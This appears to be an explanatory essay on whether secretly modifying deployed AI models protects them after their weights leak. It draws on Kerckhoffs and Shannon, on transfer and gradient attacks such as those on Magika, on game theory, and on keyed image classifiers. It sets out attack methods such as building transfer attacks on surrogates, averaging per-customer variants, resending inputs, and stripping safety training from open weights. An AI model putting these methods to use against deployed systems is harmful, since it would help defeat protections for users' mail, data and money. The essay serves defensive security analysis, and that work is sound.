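# Secret model modifications and Kerckhoffs's principle in AI security

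## Kerckhoffs's principle and the problem of a leaked model

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule of security engineering that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Cryptographers routinely design ciphers this way, but the principle's application to AI models is newer and much less settled. A developer who fears that attackers have a copy of its model can deploy a slightly different version and keep the difference secret. This *secret modification* might work like a key, or it might be a case of *security through obscurity*, which means relying on the secrecy of a system's design as a main protection. Most security engineers regard security through obscurity as a mistake.

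A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are learned during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The research organisation RAND (2024) treats them as the part of an AI system most worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with its weights could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing incidents involving Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Other developers publish their weights on purpose. The *base model* is the model whose weights the attacker holds, however the attacker got them.

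Secretly modifying the deployed model cannot prevent some misuse of the base model. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that anyone who holds a language model's weights can easily remove its safety training and run the result privately. The modification is meant to defend against a different attacker, who searches the base model offline for inputs that make it fail and then uses them on the deployed system, where other people's mail, data or money may be at stake.

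### What a copy of the weights is worth

A spam filter might have a list of 10,000 words, each with a weight that is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero.

Suppose a spam message totals +3. An attacker with *white-box access* has the weights, so they can sort the list, find two words weighted −2 each, and add both to bring the total to −1. They can work out that this message will get through without sending anything to the real filter. An attacker with only *black-box access* can send messages and see whether they arrive. If −2 is the lowest weight on the list, no single added word is enough, and 10,000 words make almost 50 million pairs. A clever attacker would not try them all, but each guess requires sending a message, and the filter's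 operator can count messages and close accounts.

An attacker who has a neural network's weights can compute the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output. The gradient takes the place of the sorted list, which isn't available here because a neural network does not attach one fixed weight to each piece of input. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient attack on Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file and route the file to the right malware scanner. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file. The attack computes the gradient, picks the bytes with the most influence, tries other values there, keeps the best change and repeats. Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail ran the same ones, so the attack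 had white-box access to a production system. With ten bytes changed, the *attack success rate*, the share of attack inputs that produce the failure the attacker wants, was about 90%. Reaching 90% took 13 bytes when the altered files also had to remain valid and working.

Now suppose the developer of the spam filter has quietly altered its weights. The attacker's two words, worth −2 each on the leaked list, are worth −1.7 and −1.6 in the deployed filter. The message totals −0.3 and still gets through. Had the alteration brought them to −1.5 and −1.4, the total would be +0.1 and the filter would block it. An attack built on one model and used on another is a *transfer attack*, and the model on which the attacker builds it is the *surrogate model*. In symbols, let θ be the weights of the base model, δ the secret change and x the attack message, written as a list of word counts. The attack survives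 whenever

θ·x + δ·x < 0.

The attacker chooses x and the developer chooses δ, each without knowing the other's choice. An attacker who has learned that developers alter their filters will add a third and a fourth harmless word, to push θ·x further below zero and leave a margin for the unknown δ. This is an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows how the defence works, but not its secret values, and designs the attack around it.

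Real networks are more complicated than sums of word weights, but an attack built on one often works on another, though this isn't guaranteed. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, attributes this to different models often sharing much of their error space, so that an input that fools one is likely to fool another. Nasr and colleagues measured the effect for Magika. They trained new models with the same architecture and similar data but a different random starting point, then built ten-byte attacks on one model and used them on another. The success rate fell from the white-box level of 90% to 35%. When they built attacks to fool many surrogate models at once, the success rate rose back towards the white-box level as the number of surrogates grew.

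Those surrogates shared no weights with their target. A lightly modified copy is much more similar to its base model than two separately trained networks are to each other, so more attacks would probably survive the change than the 35% suggests. A deployed model can also differ from the attacker's copy for reasons unrelated to defense. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies attacks on self-driving cars, where a software update may cause the difference.

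### Keys and designs

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements in *La cryptographie militaire* for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second, which became famous, was that the system must not require secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. He was referring to the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, not the key.

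Kerckhoffs reasoned that when a whole army uses a system, many officers carry copies, and the enemy may capture one in any battle. The design will therefore get out even if no one commits treason. He mentions a Spaniard who, during Napoleon's war in Spain, stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

The third requirement is that correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, that people often forget the part about changing the key. Being able to change it makes the second requirement workable. Correspondents who lose a key can agree on another word, whereas replacing a lost codebook requires somebody to compile, print and distribute a new one.

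Kerckhoffs still thought a cipher should be strong, even if its keys were easy to replace. Some of his contemporaries argued that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because a battlefield order doesn't have to stay secret longer than that, especially if the army can change keys whenever it likes. He disagreed because many messages matter for longer than a day, and an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later message under the same key. He called changing keys an essential condition of any system but a deceptive advantage, which nobody should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. The same warning applies to *rotation*, the practice of replacing a leaked model variant with a new one.

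Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, gave Kerckhoffs's principle its mathematical form in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability of being used. The key is the index i, which selects the transformation that turns a message M into a cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and its probability, but not i. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Cryptographers now call the assumption Shannon's maxim.

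Shannon counted the choice of cipher as part of the key, which answers the possible objection that real codebreakers often do not know which cipher they are facing. His example is a codebreaker who cannot tell whether an intercepted message comes from a substitution, transposition or Vigenère cipher (which switches alphabets from letter to letter). That uncertainty leaves three possibilities for the design, while the key of a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! possibilities, or about 4 × 10²⁶.

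In Shannon's terms, a secret design is a kind of key, but usually a very poor one, because there are few alternatives and nobody chose among them at random. If there is only one alternative and the enemy learns it, no secrecy remains. A large number of alternatives is necessary but not sufficient. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English ciphertext are enough, in principle, to identify the right substitution key among all 26! possibilities.

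The same distinction applies to models. One developer might announce that it adds a random number to every weight, publish the distribution of those numbers, and keep only the random generator's seed secret. The procedure is then the system and the seed is the key. Another developer might retrain its model on some extra data and tell no one. Its protection then depends on attackers not guessing what it did, and once they guess, it is hard to say how much uncertainty they still face. Most actual proposals fall somewhere between these two cases.

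Models also differ from ciphers in a way that neither developer can avoid. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong in one place yields nonsense, but an approximate copy of a model is often enough for an attacker. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who try to recover a model's weights by measuring the power consumption of the chip that runs it. Exact recovery proved extremely hard, but an approximate copy takes orders of magnitude fewer measurements and can match the original's accuracy or serve as a surrogate for building attacks.

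### How obscurity became a reproach

Hiding how a system works does make it harder to attack. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede this at the outset: if a developer builds in the best available protections and then also declines to publish the design, attackers have to work the design out before they can look for holes. The phrase became an insult because of what developers tended to do with the idea. They made obscurity the main protection, which is risky at best and at worst creates a false sense of security. (Hall and colleagues add that closed systems also lose the benefit of outside scrutiny.)

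Papernot makes a similar case against secrecy in machine learning. A black-box model may not remain one, because an insider can leak it or someone who owns a device containing it can reverse-engineer the software. Even without a leak, an attacker can train a substitute from the model's answers to well-chosen queries. The risk of exposure is a serious concern for a developer whose base model was stolen, because the organisation that failed to protect that model would now have to keep a second secret.

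Yet security engineers routinely rely on secrets outside ciphers too, and Nasr and colleagues list several from ordinary software. Address space layout randomisation loads a program at unpredictable places in memory, and a stack canary is a random value that reveals tampering when an attacker overwrites it. The way these defences work is publicly known, but the attacker doesn't know the particular value, which the computer chose at random and can replace with a new one.

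Openness works well for software but does not carry over unchanged to language models. Zingg and colleagues argue that open weights in particular raise the success rate of attacks. A programmer can fix a flaw found in open-source code, but no comparably easy and robust repair exists yet for a flaw in a language model, so publication helps attackers more than defenders. If they are right, keeping the exact deployed weights from an attacker has real value, and the objection to obscurity has to be an objection to relying on it.

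To tell whether a developer depends on a secret modification or has merely added it to other defences, one can ask what protection would remain if the secret leaked. If the developer also filters inputs, limits the number of queries and watches for suspicious accounts, an attack would take as much effort as it did before the modification, which is unwelcome but no worse than the starting point. A developer that relaxed its monitoring because attacks developed on the leaked copy had stopped working would be worse off than if it had never modified the model. Nasr and colleagues set a modest goal for their defence of Magika, which was to make the component hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest link. That seems a fair standard for a secret modification too, provided somebody has measured how much effort an adaptive attacker would need.

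### Three kinds of secret modification

Developers have three main ways to make a deployed model differ from the attacker's copy. In each, the deployed weights are θ + δ, where θ is the base model's weights and δ is the change.

*Fine-tuning* means training the model further on additional examples. The developer does not choose δ directly. It chooses the data and the amount of training, and δ is whatever results. Behaviour changes most on inputs that resemble the new examples. The architecture stays the same, and so does most of what the base model learned in its original training, which is after all the reason for fine-tuning a model instead of starting again. A developer can also fine-tune for difference as such. In a method called similarity unpairing, which Nasr and colleagues tested, training minimises the sum

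(error on the task) + λ × (similarity of the two models' gradients),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The aim is a pair of models that are equally accurate but whose gradients point an attacker in different directions. They applied it to the copy intended for publication and left the private one alone, an option that a developer loses once the weights are already out.

*Direct perturbation* skips the training. The developer computes δ by some rule, for instance by drawing a small random number for every weight, and adds it to the base model's weights. This can take seconds, and a single setting, the size of the noise, controls how far the variant departs from the base model. The variant shares the base model's architecture and training, and each weight differs only by the noise. The change helps this defence only if it alters the model's outputs, which different weights do not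 always do. If a developer swaps two neurons inside a layer, together with all their connections, many numbers in the file change place but the outputs stay the same, so every attack input works as before.

The last option is a *variant per customer*. The developer makes many changes δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on, by fine-tuning or by perturbation, and gives each customer a different one. This helps contain a leak, because a leaked copy gives white-box access to only one customer's variant, and an input that defeats that variant may fail against the others. All the variants still share θ, whether or not an attacker has seen it. The arrangement also gives attackers a new opportunity, since anyone can sign up as one or more customers and compare the variants they receive.

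### Two conditions for a legitimate secret

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the most explicit account in machine learning of how much a defender may keep secret and still claim to respect Kerckhoffs's principle. The paper is a guide to testing defences against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It starts from the assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defence works. The defender may withhold a small amount of information, as cryptographers withhold keys, but must justify doing so. The secret should generally have at least two properties.

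The secret must be easy to replace, with an efficient procedure for generating a new one if it leaks. This is Kerckhoffs's third requirement. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) extends it to all security systems, arguing that any secret could lead to a break, so a designer should have as few secrets as possible and be able to replace them easily.

The secret must also be impossible to extract, even in part. An attacker who can query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret from the answers.

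Carlini and colleagues give one example of an acceptable secret and one of an unacceptable secret. The acceptable one belongs to a defence that draws fresh random numbers every time it processes an input. The attacker may know the distribution, but the numbers used for one answer are not reused for the next. TheSECRET is unacceptable when a defence picks a single random vector r and adds it to every output of the network. The attacker sees y = f(x) + r, where f(x) is the output the network would have given without the defence, and can calculate r = y − f(x). This takes only one query if the attacker can work out f(x), which an attacker who has the network's weights can do on their own computer.

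For a modified model, replaceable would mean that the developer can quickly produce another variant from the same base model without spoiling it, and that attacks on the leaked variant do not work on the new one. Nonextractable would mean that the deployed variant's answers do not help someone who already has θ narrow down δ.

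## What theory says about hiding a model's details

Both conditions treat the secret change as a key, but a wrong guess can help an attacker more against a model than against a cipher. Trying a wrong 128-bit key rules out only one of 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An attack designed for the wrong model variant may still succeed, because attacks often transfer from one model to another.

### How much a near miss is worth

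Let p be the share of possible variants on which a given attack input works. For the spam filter, p is the probability, over the developer's random choice of δ, that θ·x + δ·x is below zero. The number of variants, which may be in the billions, is a poor measure of the protection because the attacker doesn't have to identify the right one. If p is 30%, the input is about as likely to work as a single guess at a 1.7-bit key.

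Attackers can also prepare more than one input. Suppose that each of ten inputs works on 30% of variants and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten fail against an unknown variant is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, which leaves a 97% chance of at least one success. With n inputs the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1,000 customers each have their own variant, a single input works against about 300 of them. That is a real obstacle for an attacker targeting one particular customer, but a fraudster who will take money from anybody still has about 300 potential victims.

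Lowering p increases the attacker's work, but only in proportion. If p is 3% instead of 30%, the attacker needs about 117 independent inputs to reach the same 97%. A cryptographer can double the attacker's work a hundred times over by adding a hundred bits to the key. For each doubling, a model developer has to halve p, presumably by moving the variant further from the base model, and can't do that often before the model gets worse at its job.

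The ten inputs may well not be independent, since the attacker built them all on the same base model. In the extreme case, they all work on the same 30% of variants, so the last nine add nothing. In a milder case, 60% of variants resist every input, and each input has a 75% chance against any of the rest. Each input still works on 30% of variants on average, but the ten together succeed against only 40%. This correlation helps the developer, so a careful attacker will try to make the inputs as different from each other as possible.

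Correlation between variants is more worrying. If the 1,000 variants are so alike that an input works on all of them or none, the expected number of victims is still 300, but the attacker has a 30% chance of fooling all 1,000. Small collections of models have a similar weakness. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticises an earlier scheme that picked one of three to six known models at random for each input, because an attacker might construct a single input that misleads them all.

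A fixed variant has one advantage over a defence that draws fresh random numbers for every input. If an input fails to fool a deterministic classifier once, sending it again won't help the attacker. But if the input has probability p of fooling a randomised classifier on each try, the classifier survives N tries with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the attacker can keep resending it until it works. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect the Nag Factor.

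They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One version drew new noise each time and the other reused the same noise. Given enough tries by the attacker, the randomised version did worse than the fixed one at every setting, including the original design's 100 noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues give fresh random numbers as their example of an acceptable secret, so a secret can meet both of their conditions and still fail against a persistent attacker.

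Lucas and colleagues limit the argument to settings where trying is cheap and carries no risk. Often it does carry risk. Suppose that each failed attempt has probability d of getting the attacker shut out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If the operator catches half of all failures, an attacker with p = 30% succeeds 46% of the time, and one with p = 3% succeeds only 6% of the time. If the operator catches none, both attackers are almost certain to succeed eventually, and the lower p only delays success. A secret modification is therefore most useful to a developer that also watches for failed attacks. With a variant for each customer, the 700 failures give the operator 700 chances to detect the attack, though detection does little to protect the other 300 customers if the attacker sends everything at once.

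### Replacing and extracting the secret change

Direct perturbation comes closest to having a replaceable secret. The developer can draw a new seed and produce a new variant in seconds, although it still has to test that variant. An attacker who has the leaked variant can use white-box attacks until the developer replaces it, and then has to rely on transfer attacks. The attacker's chance of success with each input then returns to p, which is lower than with white-box access but not zero.

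Replacing a fine-tuned variant takes another training run and, ideally, different data. If the developer trains on similar examples, the new δ will probably resemble the old one, and the leaked variant may be a better surrogate for the new model than the base model. For the variant to serve as something like a key, the developer would have to choose at random among many training sets that produce models that fail on different inputs.

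The requirement that nobody can extract the secret is harder to meet, and strictly speaking no useful modification can meet it. An attacker who has θ can compare the deployed model's answers with those of their own copy. The modification protects anything only if the answers sometimes differ, and each difference is evidence about δ.

Suppose the spam filter reports its score. An attacker can then learn a word's secret weight exactly by sending a message that contains only that word. An attacker interested in two words needs two messages, whatever the developer did to the other 9,998 weights. The words "even in part" matter in the condition because the attacker needs only the part of δ relevant to the attack. If the filter only delivers or blocks messages, each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the search takes longer.

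Ciphers reveal information too, as Shannon's figure of 30 letters for a substitution cipher showed. Modern cryptographers accept this because they have good reason to think nobody can do the computation needed to exploit it. A developer would need a comparable reason to believe that learning enough about δ takes more queries than its monitoring would allow. Fine-tuning may make this harder to argue, since an attacker who can guess the subject of the new examples knows what to ask about.

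If each customer has a different variant, the developer can easily replace one customer's variant at a time, but extraction is the larger problem. An attacker with twenty accounts can test each input on twenty variants and send victims only the inputs that work on most of them, so none of the testing involves a victim. If customers receive the weights themselves, a group can also average their copies. When the changes are independent random noise centred on zero, averaging m copies shrinks the noise by a factor of √m, so averaging 100 copies leaves a tenth of it. The developer would then in effect be giving customers the base model, even if it had never leaked.

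### Publishing the odds but not the draw

Game theory gives some support to secrets of the kind Shannon described, in which only the outcome of a random draw is hidden. For example, a developer might have two classifiers, each of which fails on one attack that the other resists. If the developer always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one it is can always succeed. If the developer instead chooses by coin toss, either attack fails half the time, even if the attacker knows how the choice is made.

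*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves more generally that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better in the worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the analysis to attackers who also randomise. Its main result is that the duality gap is zero, which means the defender can do equally well whether it or the attacker must announce its probabilities first. A defender who has chosen the best probabilities can therefore publish them without weakening the defence, as long as nobody learns which classifier is drawn.

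These theorems concern a single attempt, so they don't contradict the Nag Factor. They prove that good mixtures exist, but a developer still has to find one. Lucas and colleagues took three published defences that rely on random noise and held the noise constant in each. With enough noisy copies per prediction, randomised smoothing was as robust as before, and the robustness of a defence that used an energy-based model barely changed. For the third, which cleans up images with a diffusion model, accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%. They conclude that most of the robustness came from other parts of the designs. The theorems show that randomness can help, but an arbitrary random change to a model's weights may be far from the best mixture.

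### Pavlovic's case for hiding the design

A developer that secretly retrains its model is hiding part of how its system works, not just a randomly chosen value such as a key. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, defends this kind of secrecy with a distinction from game theory. A poker player's secrets are the cards in hand, while the player's type includes habits such as a dislike of risk. In a game of *imperfect information*, everyone knows the players' types but not their secrets. In a game of *incomplete information*, the types are hidden too. For a lock, the key is the secret and the mechanism is the type. Kerckhoffs and Shannon assume that the burglar knows the mechanism, but Pavlovic argues that security is a game of incomplete information, in which each side gains by studying the other's methods and hiding its own.

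The argument rests on a toy war game. An attacker and a defender hold territories on a plane, with borders of equal length and equal forces to spread along them. Each player can see the opponent's next move only at points that lie on a straight line between two points of that player's own territory. A defender who withdraws into a round fortress therefore sees nothing outside it, while the attacker surrounds the fortress, sees where the defence is thinnest, and attacks there. If the defender instead gives up some ground and lets the attacker advance into a pocket, the defender can see the attacker's moves and wins in the long run, provided there was enough ground to give up.

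Pavlovic's game supports monitoring attackers more directly than it supports hiding from them. The defender wins by learning about the attacker, and Pavlovic infers by extension that hiding the defender's type should also help. Pavlovic explicitly makes this inference conditional on further work confirming the model, and concedes that the attacker in the game takes every bait, which real attackers don't.

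Pavlovic doesn't think designs stay hidden, either. Encrypted DVDs carried their own decryption key because players needed it to show the film, so the protection depended on people not knowing where the key was. Reverse engineers found it. Pavlovic treats such failures as normal, since obscurity fades and the defender has to restore it, but agrees that learning how a lock works is much easier than finding the right key.

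The paper's other proposal is to build systems for which an attack is easy to run but very hard to invent. This looks unpromising for neural networks, because attackers who have the weights can find an attack with a standard gradient method, which takes little invention. Pavlovic's argument gives a developer a reason not to publicize how it modified its model, but very little reason to rely on those details staying secret.

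### What attackers gain from knowing about a defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) study a narrower secret. They measure how much an attacker gains from knowing whether a model has any defence against adversarial examples, without knowing which defence. They ran nine transfer attacks using 181 image classifiers, some defended and some not. Eighteen served as surrogates and the others as targets. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

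The table shows the targets' average error rate under the nine attacks. The number in brackets is the increase, in percentage points, over their error rate without an attack.

| Images | Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 77.4% (+71.4) | 25.3% (+19.3) |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 14.8% (+2.5) | 20.4% (+8.1) |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 57.4% (+33.3) | 31.3% (+7.1) |
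| ImageNet | Defended | 30.0% (+1.7) | 32.3% (+4.0) |

Attackers did better on average when the surrogate matched the target. For VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, a matching surrogate raised the damage to defended CIFAR-10 models from 3.4 points to 17.2. The match did not have to be close, since attacks transferred between models with different defences, and more robust surrogates were not reliably better. Another attack, LGV, worked well against undefended CIFAR-10 models even with most defended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues think this is because LGV keeps training the surrogate, which may undo its defences. An attacker facing a secretly modified model could likewise keep modifying their own copy.

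Fenaux and colleagues compare two games to find the value of secrecy itself. In both, the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate model, and the developer picks a defended or undefended target model. In the secret game, they choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the open game, the attacker sees the developer's choice before choosing.

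The sums are short enough to do by hand for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet. Against a defended target, the error rate is 30.01% with an undefended surrogate and 36.41% with a defended one. Against an undefended target, the figures are 58.16% and 34.84%. A developer that must show its choice should defend, and the attacker then matches it and gets 36.41%. A developer that can keep its choice secret does slightly better by using an undefended model with some probability q, chosen so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring either surrogate:

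58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy has saved the developer 0.34 points.

The other differences are about as small. On CIFAR-10, knowing the developer's choice helped five of the nine attacks, by an average of 0.46 points. On ImageNet, it helped six, by an average of 0.33 points. Averaged over all nine attacks, the gains were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. The largest single gain was 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose which of the nine attacks to use, as a real attacker would, knowing the developer's choice gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

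Knowing whether the developer defends the model helps an attacker so little because a sensible developer nearly always does, and a sensible attacker nearly always assumes this. Fenaux and colleagues correctly conclude that developers in their game can benefit from hiding whether they defend their models, but their results show a much larger benefit from the defence itself. Even when the attacker uses a matching surrogate, the average error rate on CIFAR-10 is 20.4% for defended targets and 77.4% for undefended ones.

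The comparison also depends on the open game's requirement that the developer commit to one model. The developer may not announce that it will use an undefended model 21.5% of the time. If it could, the attacker would do no better than 36.07%, for the same reason that publishing the odds of the coin toss gave the attacker no advantage. The developer therefore loses the 0.34 points by revealing the draw, and could publish its whole policy without losing them. The secret in these games is also only a single yes or no. Hiding the exact weights might help the developer much more, but the experiment was not designed to measure that.

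### Who finds the flaws first

The discussion so far has covered only attackers examining the model. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, also consider researchers who look for flaws in order to report them. They ask who will find a flaw first if some systems are *open*, meaning easy and safe for outsiders to examine, and others are *closed*.

The simplest version has two hackers and two systems. The systems are identical except that examining the closed one costs k. Each hacker is malicious with probability β and otherwise well-meaning, and chooses one system to examine. If both choose the same system, the more skilled hacker is more likely to find the flaw first. Malicious hackers gain more from a flaw because they can sell or exploit it, while well-meaning hackers usually get a modest bounty and some professional credit.

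Suppose that one hacker in ten is malicious, that a flaw is worth 10 to a malicious hacker and 3 to a well-meaning one, that k is 2, and that the hackers are equally skilled. Suppose also that malicious hackers choose the closed system and well-meaning ones choose the open system. Anyone who chooses the open system then has a 90% chance of meeting a rival and so wins 55% of the time, while anyone who chooses the closed system wins 95% of the time. A malicious hacker expects 5.5 from the open system and 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 from the closed one. A well-meaning hacker expects 1.65 from the open system and 2.85 − 2 = 0.85 from the closed one. Neither has a reason to switch, so if anyone finds the closed system's flaw, it will be a malicious hacker, even though nine hackers in ten mean well.

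Economists call this adverse selection. The barrier to entry keeps out the hackers with less to gain, who are the ones the developer wants to attract. Park and Park prove that in the two-hacker model, a flaw found in the closed system is always more likely to have been found by a malicious hacker than one found in the open system, provided that the malicious hacker's reward is at least 2k. If the reward is smaller, the closed system may deter both hackers, so enough obscurity does work in this small model. With k = 6 in the example, both would examine the open system and leave the closed one alone.

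Their main theorem covers many hackers and many systems of different value. If anyone examines the closed systems, malicious hackers win a larger share of the value there than in the open ones. With enough hackers, a malicious hacker is also more likely to find the flaw first in any closed system than in any open one, and a well-meaning hacker is less likely to. In calculations where a fifth of hackers were malicious, six hackers were enough in the most favourable case and a few dozen in many others, but the bound rose to 4,303 when malicious and well-meaning hackers had nearly the same motivation and the closed system was expensive to examine.

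The theorem assumes that closed systems take more effort to examine than open ones, which take none for at least some well-meaning hackers. It also assumes that malicious hackers tend to gain more than well-meaning ones, especially among the most motivated, but are no more skilled. Everyone is assumed to respond sensibly to these incentives and to have a correct idea of how the others behave. Well-meaning hackers are assumed to report the flaws they find, which the developer can then fix. The model does not cover what happens after discovery.

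An older theorem, by contrast, implies that closing a program does not change how quickly attackers find bugs, provided they do not choose their targets. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* starts from the observation that after t hours of testing and repair, a large program's failure rate is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the code. If closing the program makes every bug λ times harder to find, attackers find each remaining bug λ times more slowly, but testers have also removed fewer bugs, and the two effects cancel. The result assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately.

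Anderson focuses mainly on how real systems depart from this ideal. A developer's staff can test a secret variant with full access, so secrecy slows attackers more than it slows staff. Correlated flaws can instead favour attackers. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors, whose obscure design drew little attention outside the payment industry for many years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Variants that share a base model may fail in the same way.

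Park and Park's result applies only loosely to a secretly modified model. If the base model is public, well-meaning researchers can examine it as easily as attackers can, and some of the flaws they report will also exist in the variant. In the theorem, being open also means promising not to sue researchers and paying them for their findings, which a developer can do while keeping its exact weights secret. The assumption about repair fits worst, because Zingg and colleagues argue that flaws in language models have no comparably easy fix. If a report doesn't lead to a repair, it matters less who found the flaw first.

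### Two different questions, and a missing one

Fenaux and colleagues find a small benefit in secrecy, while Park and Park find that it does harm. The findings are compatible because they address different questions. Fenaux and colleagues study how well an attack works on an existing model that nobody is repairing. Park and Park study who discovers a flaw, and they assume that a malicious hacker who finds one can exploit it. A secret variant could lower the success rate of every transferred attack and also leave more of its own flaws for malicious hackers to find first. Which effect is larger depends on how much outsiders' reports would have helped the developer.

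Neither analysis includes a secret that the developer regularly replaces. In the game that Fenaux and colleagues study, each side chooses only once. Park and Park suggest treating a longer search as a series of games, but a closed system stays closed in the same way throughout the series. *MTDeep* (2017) comes closer, with a repeated game in which the defender picks a network at random for each input, using probabilities calculated in advance. However, its guarantee covers only a set of known attacks, and the networks stay the same.

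Rotation can stop attacks that depend on learning about δ. If attackers need 1,000 queries to learn enough, and the developer replaces the variant after every 500, they never get to use what they have learned. But each new variant gives an input built using only the base model another chance to work. Suppose a developer replaces its variant every month and the draws are independent. An attacker who sends the same input once a month, with a 30% chance of success each time, has a 97% chance of getting through within ten months.

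## Experiments with secret keys in image classifiers

The arithmetic in the last section depends on p, the share of variants on which an attack works, which can only be found by experiment. From 2018 onwards, several research groups measured something close to p for image classifiers. They tried to follow Kerckhoffs's principle strictly by publishing the whole defence except for a secret key. The early results looked excellent, but they held up much less well against attackers who used stolen weights or the deployed model's outputs in ways the designers had ruled out.

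### Scrambling the whole image

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, put a secret step in front of an ordinary classifier. The developer chooses a random reordering of an image's pixels as the key, applies it to every training image, and trains the network on the scrambled images. In use, the same reordering is applied to each new image before the network classifies it. The test images were 28 by 28 pixels, so there were 784! possible orders, far too many to try.

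Scrambling may protect an image classifier because convolutional networks, the kind used here, look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. A network that can no longer find those patterns has to tell the classes apart in some other way, so it fails on different inputs. Losing the patterns also tends to make it less accurate. Scrambling would do nothing for the spam filter. If the developer shuffled the word list before training, each word would get the same weight in its new place, and every message would have the same total as before.

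Taran and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the architecture, has the training data and can see the system's label for any input, but doesn't know the key or see the system's internal computations. They built attack images on an ordinary classifier and tried them on the keyed one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the images fooled the ordinary classifier 92–100% of the time and the keyed one 9–18% of the time. Without an attack, the key raised the error rate from 1% to between 1.4% and 3%, depending on the network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the key raised the error rate without an attack from 7.5% to 11.5%. The strongest attacks then raised it only to between 12% and 13.5%, although a cruder one raised it to 27.5%. Taran and colleagues left for future work attacks that query the system instead of using gradients.

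The method's accuracy fell quickly as the images got harder. When other researchers tried it on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65%, against 95% for an ordinary model, and on ImageNet it was only 10%. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), a follow-up from the group that proposed the method, describes this drop in accuracy as the main disadvantage of keyed defences.

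A key can also be applied to the network's output. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) gave each class a random string of bits and trained the network to output the string instead of the class. If an output matches no string on the secret list, the system rejects the image as an attack. They assume the attacker knows the original network and the method, but not the strings or the weights of the final layer. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.25% to 98.62%, and the keyed network either rejected or correctly classified 94–99% of the attack images. However, those images were generated using the original network, so the test only measures the defence against an attacker who doesn't try to get around it.

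### Scrambling within blocks

In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) kept more of the picture intact. The developer cuts each image into blocks of, for example, 4 × 4 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a block of this size holds 48 numbers. The developer uses the key to transform these numbers in the same way in every block, without moving the blocks. In *pixel shuffling*, the key is a new order for the 48 numbers. In *bit flipping*, the key determines which half of the numbers to change, and each value v in that half becomes 255 − v. *FFX encryption* instead replaces the selected half using a lookup table that depends on a password.

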